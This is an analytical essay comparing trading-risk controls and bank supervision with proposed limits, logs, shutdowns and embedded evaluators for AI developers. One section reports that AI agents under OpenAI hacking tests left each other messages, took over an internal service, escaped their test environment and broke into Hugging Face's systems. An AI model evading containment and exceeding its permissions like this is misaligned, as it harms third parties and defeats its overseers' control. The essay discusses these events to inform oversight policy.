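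The market access rule had already been in force for a year, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a desk accidentally traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more widely.

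The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule and hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. By then Knight had merged with a rival. The accident had cost it 38 times as much as the fine, so the penalty probably mattered more to other brokers, who could read in the order which missing controls the SEC considered a violation.

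### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value, and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The field the trader used to check the total should have shown the error, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale.

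The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces how much of the basket got past each control.

| Stage | What happened | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The trader created the basket | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on individual orders | Software cancelled 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Entry to the execution system | Software rejected 7 orders because of missing data or closed markets | $189 billion |
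| Automatic checks during trading | Software suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Cancellation at 9:10 a.m. | The trader withdrew the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The software also produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down, as the software allowed. A hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the bank hadn't added one in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The bank had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began and hadn't reviewed it since.

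Human monitoring did worse than the software. The team that normally watched these orders was away on planned leave. Its replacements called around the bank and checked the news to find out why European markets were falling, while 284 alerts about their own bank's orders went unanswered. The trader noticed the mistake alone, about 11 minutes after sending the orders, and then cancelled the basket. A second team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

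Citigroup's controls stopped about 94% of the basket and the trader cancelled most of the rest by hand, but the $1.4 billion that got through was 24 times what the trader meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The damage could have been much worse if the trader hadn't happened to choose an algorithm that spread the sale over the whole day.

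Two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. Long before the fines, within 11 days of the accident, the bank had fixed the most obvious gaps by adding a $4 billion limit on baskets, cutting the limit on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million and restoring the 5% price threshold.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives reason to doubt that supervisors can get such fixes made beforehand. The authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. The bank had dealt with most of the weaknesses its own reviewers found in those years, but it still lacked the one limit that would have stopped the basket. It had also tested each trading system separately, without following an order through all of them. In July 2022 the authority required a review by an outside expert, and the bank expected to finish the remaining repairs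 by the end of 2025.

### Two Sigma's unlocked models

Limits on orders wouldn't have helped at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using statistical models. According to an SEC order from January 2025, employees recognised by March 2019 that too many people could change the stored settings of live models. The firm didn't fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed more than a dozen models without permission. As a result, some funds made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others made about $165 million less.

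A check on price and size could have passed all of those trades, because nothing about them was unusual. The firm had a process for approving models, but it hadn't locked their settings afterwards, so the models making the trades were no longer the ones it had approved.

Two Sigma paid a $90 million penalty. It had already repaid the $165 million to the clients who lost out and restricted access to the settings, so the penalty was mainly for waiting more than four years to act. A change log like the one in RTS 6 would address the problem directly if someone regularly compared it with the running software.

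### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined compliance with RTS 6 at ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many of them, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's internal servers.

Some firms, however, tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had out-of-date policies. Compliance staff at several firms didn't understand the algorithms well enough to question the people running them. The FCA had two firms formally attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request. The FCA had made no further data requests by September, the month after it published the review.

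The hard limits were the strongest part, which is reassuring because they provide most of the protection in an emergency. But the FCA relied heavily on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, along with a data request and meetings. Knight had also found no problems in its self-assessment. A more convincing test would be to send an absurd order through a copy of each firm's systems and see where it stopped.

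### Why limits work on an algorithm nobody understands

An order is a short message that states a security, whether to buy or sell it, a quantity and usually a price. Software can read the whole message and add the order to the others the firm has sent. If a firm caps its holdings at $200 million and expects to be able to sell before prices fall by more than 20%, the most it expects to lose is about $40 million. The 20% is a guess about the market, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether a ten-line program or a large neural network chose the shares.

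An algorithm can trade on an exchange only through a member firm, which is responsible for the algorithm's orders and can block them. The exchange can also halt all trading at once, and a 15-minute delay in selling shares is rarely disastrous.

Trading firms also have a financial incentive to want working limits, since Knight and Citigroup lost their own money when they failed to build them. Ordinary trading algorithms don't try to get around their limits, but traders sometimes do, so the rules don't let traders control them.

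Limits can't be used to determine whether a trade is sensible or legal. For example, a manipulator could mislead other traders by placing orders of normal price and size, then canceling them before they execute. Firms use separate surveillance software to look for such patterns, and RTS 6 allows its alerts to come as late as the next trading day.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

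There had been several earlier warnings, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Late in the month, an OpenAI team notices some of this and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
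| 5 July | After the shared service fails, staff find that someone has taken control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
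| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's logs therefore revealed the attack before OpenAI's monitoring did.

OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. It brought in outside investigators and announced work on containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the economic damage minimal but warns that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He cites the incident as a reason to slow AI development and place outside evaluators inside developers.

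The alert on 27 June worked better than Knight's emails, because people read it and traced it to the right test. They could have stopped the test but decided not to. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. If a fixed rule had suspended the tests until someone outside the team approved a restart, OpenAI would have had two weeks to investigate before the break-in. That might have prevented it, though the agents were good at finding new routes.

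The restart on 7 July also resembles Knight's response to its test-data accident. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and carried on, and the agents found another weakness in the same service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

### Limits, logs and shutdowns for agents

Most trading controls have an equivalent for AI agents, but none of them transfers completely.

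| Trading control | Equivalent for agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Cap on spending, computation or number of actions | A cheap action can do great harm |
| Restrictions on who can trade what | Permissions for files, accounts and websites | An agent may find or steal wider access |
| Audit trail | Log of every action, stored where the agent can't edit it | Many effects occur on other people's computers |
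| Kill switch | Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials | Stolen data and software left elsewhere remain |
| Exchange-wide halt | None | Agents have no common exchange |

Spending limits are the simplest control to copy. A company that gives a shopping agent a prepaid card with $500 on it knows roughly how much it can lose. But a spending limit would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents got in through flaws in its software and with passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet, which cost nothing to use.

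Permissions are more relevant, and OpenAI had them, but the agents escaped through the internal service that was supposed to give them controlled access to software. Trading firms seldom have to worry that an algorithm will search for bugs in the program that checks its orders, but AI developers do have to worry about agents attacking their controls. They therefore need a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, and alerts that still work if an agent takes over the service.

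The lack of a common exchange is harder to fix. An agent can send commands to almost any computer on the internet, and no authority can pause all those computers for 15 minutes. The closest thing to a common checkpoint is the developer's own servers, which compute every step for the models they host. This puts the developer in a position like a broker's. A rule modelled on the market access rule could require every customer's agents to pass through checks that only the developer can change.

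Such a rule would miss models that people have downloaded and run themselves. The developer may also see a command without knowing its effect. The same instruction to delete a folder could remove test files or a hospital's patient records, depending on where the agent sends it. Regulators could add duties at other points that many agents have to pass through, such as payment networks, cloud providers and companies' own networks. Each would catch only some problems, as each of Citigroup's controls did.

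A duty to be able to shut agents down would transfer best. RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including how they shut down an algorithm, and to keep staff whom regulators and exchanges can reach through tested contact procedures. A supervisor could ask a developer to show that it can stop all of a model's agents and revoke their credentials, and could time how long this takes. The developer would also need written triggers for a shutdown and a person on duty with the authority to order one. It would need a list of outside companies to warn as well; OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion a week after it ended.

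The triggers can be stricter during tests than in public use. If a false alarm interrupts a hacking test, the developer loses some computing time and perhaps a few days. But stopping a customer's agent halfway through moving a company's database could leave the company worse off than letting it finish. RTS 6 addresses a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market. For agents in public use, developers would need to plan how to leave unfinished work in a safe state.

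Developers have a weaker incentive than trading firms to get these controls right. Knight paid for its own mistake, while OpenAI's agents damaged another company's systems. A developer that had to compensate the victims would have more reason to stop a doubtful test at the first alert.

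## Stationing examiners inside banks

Supervisors assign a team of examiners to follow each of the largest US banks all year because software can block a trading order that exceeds a limit but cannot judge whether a bank's managers understand the risks they are taking. The examiner teams are the closest model in finance for the embedded evaluators that some AI developers have begun to let in.

An annual visit isn't enough for a big bank, because the bank can move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. Its standard reports are also incomplete. Tarullo recounts that under the first international capital rules, banks needed no capital for credit lines of up to a year, so they wrote many that lasted just under a year. Regulators later imposed a charge on all committed lines. Some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines and informally assure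 customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report those lines, so an examiner has to be close enough to the bank to notice them.

### A year with a dedicated team

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised about a dozen of the largest firms. All six writers worked at the New York Fed, and their figures end in 2014. That year, each firm had a dedicated team averaging 12 people, plus about nine specialists in particular risks.

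| Team member | Follows | Main contacts at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Senior supervisory officer | The whole firm | Chief executive and directors |
| Financial analyst | Earnings, capital and liquidity | Chief financial officer |
| Business line specialist | Strategy and results of a major business | Head of that business |
| Corporate function specialist | Governance, pay and progress on earlier findings | Chief operating officer |
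| Risk specialist | One type of risk, such as credit or liquidity | Internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff |

At the start of each year, the team assesses the biggest risks at the bank. The senior officer turns this assessment into a plan, which the bank never sees. A committee of Federal Reserve officials sets the final priorities and revisits them twice a year.

Examiners spend most of their time reading and talking. They can ask for any report the bank produces, and they are especially interested in papers written for the board, which can show what directors knew when they made a decision. A big bank sends more than anyone can read closely, so examiners mostly look for what has changed. In meetings they ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several managers the same question, because conflicting answers can point to a problem.

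If something looks wrong, the team can investigate informally or open a formal, targeted examination with a written scope and a final report. Teams often prefer to investigate informally because it is quicker, although management officially sets aside staff time for a formal examination. Formal examinations of single firms took only about an eighth of the teams' time in 2014.

The team sends the bank its findings in writing. Besides MRAs, the Federal Reserve issues "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs) for urgent or repeated problems. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed sent its largest firms about 1,340 MRAs and 160 MRIAs, or roughly 125 findings per firm. The bank drafts a plan to fix each problem, and examiners close the finding once they think the fix will last. The MRAs that were closed took 1.4 years on average, and about half of all the MRAs were still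 open at the end of the period. The unresolved MRIAs had been open for an average of 1.8 years.

Once a year the team proposes ratings from 1 to 5 for the firm's risk management, its financial condition and the firm overall. Senior officials review the largest firms' ratings at the same time, so that a 2 in New York means roughly the same as a 2 in San Francisco. The ratings are confidential, but a poor one can stop a bank from buying another bank or opening branches.

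"Resident" examiners now spend less time at the banks than the name suggests. For about ten years, the New York teams spent roughly 90% of their time there. By 2014 the share had fallen to 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building permanently. Examiners could read the banks' systems remotely, and their managers wanted them to talk to other teams more and to be more independent of the bankers.

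### Banks that got extra attention

It is hard to measure whether this attention makes banks safer. Supervisors spend the most time on banks that already worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's geography to get around this problem. Each of the Fed's 12 districts oversees the bank holding companies based there, and examiners give extra time to the biggest ones. A bank can be among the five biggest in a district with few large banks, even if it would not be in New York. Banks in a district's top five get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside the top five in their own districts, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog.

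The three economists matched these banks with banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity and business, but weren't among the biggest locally. The records of supervisors' hours run from 2006 to 2014, according to slides from the New York Fed, so they include the financial crisis. The banks that received more attention had bad-loan ratios 15% to 25% lower than their matches and steadier earnings, and the difference in risk was greater in downturns. Their growth and profitability were about the same as their matches'. The economists estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9% to 10%, and that this made a bank safer by about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would.

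That is a large gain in safety from some extra hours, perhaps suspiciously large. A bank that dominates its region may face less competition and so have less reason to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues' results held up when they accounted for this in several ways, but they concede that they can't rule it out. They also worked for one of the supervisors and used confidential records that outsiders can't check. Because they measured total hours, they can't tell which activities helped or whether it mattered that examiners sat inside the bank.

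### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

The stronger evidence comes from *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), which uses a supervisor's botched office move to study savings and loan associations. These associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, and the official reasons included Dallas's better airport.

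The relocation packages were small, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, the normal load was three thrifts per supervisor.

The move was unrelated to the thrifts' condition, so the economists could compare them with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules. Relative to that group, the thrifts that lost their supervisors increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about seven percentage points. They also grew faster, used accounting gimmicks to inflate their capital, and were more likely to fail. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent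 thrifts.

Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, didn't behave this way, which is evidence against the Texas economy as the explanation. In 1986 Washington sent in 250 examiners and supervisors from around the country, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. An earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) reports that the extra risk-taking stopped after the reinforcements arrived.

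Evidence on supervision is rarely cleaner than this, but it shows what happened when nearly all supervision disappeared from an industry that Congress had just allowed into riskier businesses. We can't infer much from it about what a modern bank would do if its team of examiners shrank from 21 people to 15.

Washington employed the thrifts' examiners separately from the regional supervisors. The examiners checked the books for technical breaches but couldn't ask a thrift to correct anything. The people who resigned in 1983 were regional supervisors, who could ask for corrections. The district kept more of its examiners, but the number of examinations also fell sharply, so the study can't separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of doing fewer examinations. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that examiners who can only find facts are enough.

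### Different examiners at the same bank

Extra hours may not help much if the examiner is lenient. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance, and they use the same rating scale. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared the ratings each side gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the federal downgrades. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. Kandrac and Schlusche also infer from the study that banks put off fixing problems until the stricter examiners arrive.

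So a bank's rating depends partly on whose turn it is to examine the bank. Banks can also change supervisors permanently by switching between a state and a national charter. Hirtle and colleagues cite research in which banks that switched typically got a better rating from the new supervisor.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and it quadrupled in size within a few years. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had invested much of its deposit money in long-term government-backed bonds. Its securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage point rise in interest rates cut their value by about 6%. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and the bank had given up its hedges against a rise. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of the year,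 but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion. The capital rules let it leave out most of the loss as long as it didn't sell the bonds.

This timeline draws on Tarullo and on the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, which Michael Barr led.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on how the bank manages its liquidity |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
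| July 2022 | The bank falls short in its own 30-day liquidity test, and supervisors take no action |
| August 2022 | Supervisors rate its governance and controls "deficient" |
| November 2022 | Examiners criticise its modelling of interest rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tries to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw over $40 billion, and the bank expects to lose another $100 billion the next day |
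| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close the bank |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Barr's review. That count is hard to interpret. The largest firms supervised by the New York Fed had about 60 open findings each in November 2014, though they were much bigger and more complex. Neither the board nor the examiner's boss can tell from a list of 31 problems which one could close the bank within two days.

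The examiners' findings mostly concerned procedures. They criticised the bank's process for managing liquidity but paid much less attention to its actual liquidity, which was getting worse. Tarullo finds no sign in the published documents that the examiners grasped how much rising interest rates could cost the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that they were reassured by the bank's growing holdings of Treasury bonds, which are safe from default but lose value when rates rise. When the bank's own risk models gave bad results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, and even then the examiners didn't respond quickly or forcefully.

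Several things discouraged supervisors from escalating. The bank's reported capital was well above the minimum. The bank had also grown so quickly that examiners used to a smaller regional bank had trouble keeping up. In his review, Barr also blamed a change in policy under earlier leaders, which had led staff to gather more evidence before they acted. After the August rating, staff began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that covers several problems at once. They spent more than seven months on it and hadn't delivered it when the bank failed.

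A Federal Reserve model in Washington had also indicated a possible liquidity problem, and nobody followed up. Tarullo can't tell from the record how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from slow or demanding superiors. He sees some value in a formal process for requests to escalate, with named officials and deadlines. Such a process would at least record who refused a request. The GAO suggested something similar in 2024.

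### Why examiners stick to the checklist

Tarullo believes supervision makes banks safer when agency leaders support it. But he doesn't think these failures were bad luck, and he is "reasonably confident" that supervision breaks down often enough to need major changes.

Tarullo's most persuasive argument is that examiners have a career incentive to stick to the risks their agency's leaders tell them to look into. Leaders often have good reasons for listing these risks, but the list gets longer over time. An examiner is safe working through it but risks a reprimand this year for neglecting it to follow a hunch, and the failure that would prove the hunch right may be years away or never come. Tarullo says the numerous supervisors he has asked about this answer along these lines. The list also encourages examiners to write up small faults in the areas it covers, so a bank can have good reason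 to complain about petty criticism while its examiners overlook the problem that will cause it to fail.

Supervisors also have more to examine. The assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the OCC's examiner workforce grew by about 27%.

Supervisors face political pressure to be lenient in good years, when hardly anyone outside their agencies wants banks to lend less. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to rein in lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and so did members of Congress from both parties, who said it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

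Agency heads may soon have less protection from this pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from firing the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the reasoning to cover the OCC and the FDIC too, though probably not the Federal Reserve.

He finds problems with most of the several remedies he considers. Some academics propose paying examiners a bonus linked to the market price of their bank's shares and debt, but investors can't price in a problem that the examiner is supposed to discover. For eight US banks whose failure could threaten the global financial system, the Federal Reserve uses overlapping committees in which staff can raise a worry informally, without staking their reputation on it. Extending this to thousands of banks would take far more skilled people than the agencies have.

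Tarullo puts the most hope in artificial intelligence, though he admits this is speculation. The agencies would build a model that reads confidential reports on every bank and flags anomalies, and examiners would have to file an account of what they did about each one. The model would help with the reading, but the Federal Reserve already had one that flagged Silicon Valley Bank, so requiring examiners to respond seems more valuable than the flagging itself.

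### Capture, secrecy and the attempted cures

Regulatory capture happens when officials serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Resident examiners look especially vulnerable to it because they deal with the same bankers every day and could earn much more by joining them.

The evidence that examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there is weaker than one might expect. Tarullo points out that a bank has more use for a rigorous examiner than for a lenient one. He cites research on moves between regulators and banks which suggests that banks hire supervisors for their expertise, particularly when enforcement gets tougher. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the claim that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking.

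Capture can happen without a job offer, though. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before she lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Journalists who published excerpts in 2014 thought some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank. If so, their reluctance looks more like ordinary politeness towards people they saw regularly than corruption.

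The agencies have tried several remedies. The Federal Reserve moves team members to another bank at least every five years, with occasional extensions. Eisenbach and colleagues report that the heads of the New York teams stayed for an average of only 2.3 years, which is not long to learn a bank with thousands of employees and businesses in dozens of countries. The OCC also uses rotation and term limits, but Hsu notes that its examiners in charge of large banks have spent an average of 29 years at the agency, so an examiner who is new to a bank can still be experienced.

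Federal law also bars senior examiners from taking a paid job with a bank they recently oversaw until a year after they leave the government. The ban doesn't cover junior staff or jobs at rival banks.

Horizontal reviews let superiors compare examination teams. If eight teams ask eight banks the same question and only one reports no problems, its superiors can ask why. When an examiner drops a finding after meeting with the bank, someone else can check that decision only if the examiner wrote down the reason. In a 2019 review, the GAO warned that weaknesses in the OCC's documentation requirements left the agency more vulnerable to capture at large banks.

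None of these remedies has had a test like the one the Dallas move provided. Secrecy makes such a test difficult, and it skews the criticism supervisors hear toward complaints that examiners are too harsh. A bank will take those complaints to the agency or to a friendly member of Congress, but it has no reason to report an examiner who is too lenient, and nobody else knows about the leniency.

The public usually sees how examiners handled a bank only after it has failed. Since 1991 the agencies' inspectors general have had to investigate failures that cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, with the threshold now at $50 million. Most of these reports concern small banks, and none can show how many banks survived because an examiner intervened. Publishing more findings while banks are still open might put more pressure on them to fix the problems, but Tarullo suspects that examiners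 would then make their criticisms informally.

Secrecy also lets agency leaders change policy quietly. They can tell staff to be more lenient about some practice, or demand more proof before any escalation, without proposing a rule for public comment. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation".

### The higher bar for criticism

Much of the loosening since 2025 has been public. In a June 2025 speech, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said supervisors should focus on material financial risks and give less attention to processes and documentation. The OCC and FDIC wrote a similar standard into their August 2026 rule on matters requiring attention (MRAs). In autumn 2025, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%. In April 2026, it began requiring specific approval for every horizontal review, which limits one of the better checks on a captured or overworked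 team.

The agencies argue that examiners had focused so much on banks' procedures that they neglected the banks' finances. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this, since its examiners wrote findings about liquidity planning while the bank was losing liquidity. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes demand paperwork for its own sake, but he calls the new focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". Financial ratios can look healthy even when bad practices make them meaningless. He adds that outsiders can't tell which checks examiners now skip. These might include checks on the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, an area with strong evidence of underreporting.

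The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. A bank can now count as "well managed" despite deficient governance and controls if its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank had that combination of ratings in August 2022 and lost its well-managed status, which restricted its acquisitions. Under the new system, it would have kept that status.

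Under the 2026 standard, an examiner issuing an MRA that summer would have had to link weak liquidity planning to material financial harm at a bank whose reported capital was well above the minimum. The examiner could have done so by valuing the bonds at market prices and asking what would happen if depositors left. Nothing in the published record suggests that the team did this calculation in 2022, when it needed less proof to criticise the bank.

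## Stationing evaluators inside AI companies

A resident examiner works for an agency that can demand documents, lower a bank's rating and, as a last resort, have the bank closed. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access similar to an examiner's. But these evaluators work for nonprofits and private companies, and no law requires either developer to keep them.

### The case for supervising developers

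Wills would begin with a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the company submitted to supervision. A developer that locked its supervisors out would have to stop those activities. Supervisors would start with routine reports on the developer's activities, safeguards and test results, and ask for more if something worried them. In the early years they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

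While supervisors are learning enough to write rules, they could also find out about models that a developer uses internally but hasn't announced. Officials who only follow product launches would miss those models.

A new model can do damage inside the company months before its release, which is the main reason to supervise continuously instead of visiting once a year. Continuous supervision is expensive, so governments mostly keep it for industries with few firms and very damaging accidents. The United States has resident inspectors at its 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve gives its most intensive supervision to eight bank holding companies. Only a few US companies build frontier models, so the cost would be manageable.

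Supervisors may not need a permanent office at an AI developer, because nearly everything they would inspect is on a server. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have pumps and valves to look at. An on-site office is still useful for talking to staff and for testing model weights that the company doesn't want to leave the building.

In September, Amodei made a narrower proposal that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He made this the first of three steps towards slower AI development. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian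 states. Evaluators come first because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers.

Amodei modeled evaluators' access on that of bank examiners but did not give them examiners' authority. Under his plan, evaluators check and report, while Wills's supervisors could stop a training run. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how far AI systems can take over the work of improving themselves.

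### Who is inside now

METR's team came first. Anthropic had begun giving the team employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

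Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR has more access than these other evaluators and broader rights to publish. Anthropic concedes that there are no set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

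OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in mid-November: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for examining how models work. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge, as described, by inviting an undemanding evaluator for a short visit.

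| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Statute | None; voluntary commitment | None; company partnership | None; company agreements |
| Who selects them | A government agency | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The agency, partly from compulsory charges on banks | METR's donors; AI companies supply free use of their models | Accenture and Anthropic both invest | METR takes no cash from AI companies |
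| Access | Almost any record, meeting or employee | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Less than METR | Within an agreed scope |
| Staff | About 21 per large firm at the New York Fed in 2014 | Six | A team led by Faculty | Teams from four organisations |
| Publication | Confidential | METR publishes, with no company veto | More limited rights than METR | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
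| Redaction | The agency controls disclosure | Anthropic decides, within set categories | Anthropic has more control than it has over METR | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Power to stop anything | The agency can issue binding orders | None | None | None |

### What examiners have that evaluators lack

Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor who specialises in banking, told CNBC in September that embedded evaluators, unlike bank examiners, have no enforcement powers behind them (last row of the table).

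The missing powers also affect what evaluators can learn. Lying to a bank examiner or obstructing an examination is a federal crime. An Anthropic employee who misled METR would probably risk dismissal at worst, and not even that if their manager wanted METR misled.

SE Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, objects to nearly everything else about it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

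Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It has published a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

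The complaint about funding seems the weakest of these, since the money passes through two other organisations and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic. The free tokens deserve more attention, because METR needs a lot of computation to test models and a developer could stop supplying it, whereas a bank examiner doesn't depend on gifts from the bank.

The staffing complaint is weaker than it looks. A bank with 200,000 employees and 21 examiners from the New York Fed has about one examiner for every 9,500 employees, though the OCC sends its own team as well. At a developer with 6,000 employees, six evaluators would be one for every 1,000. This ratio makes METR's coverage look better than it is, because AI agents do a growing share of a developer's work and can produce far more of it than six people can read, but the New York Fed's examiners couldn't read everything either.

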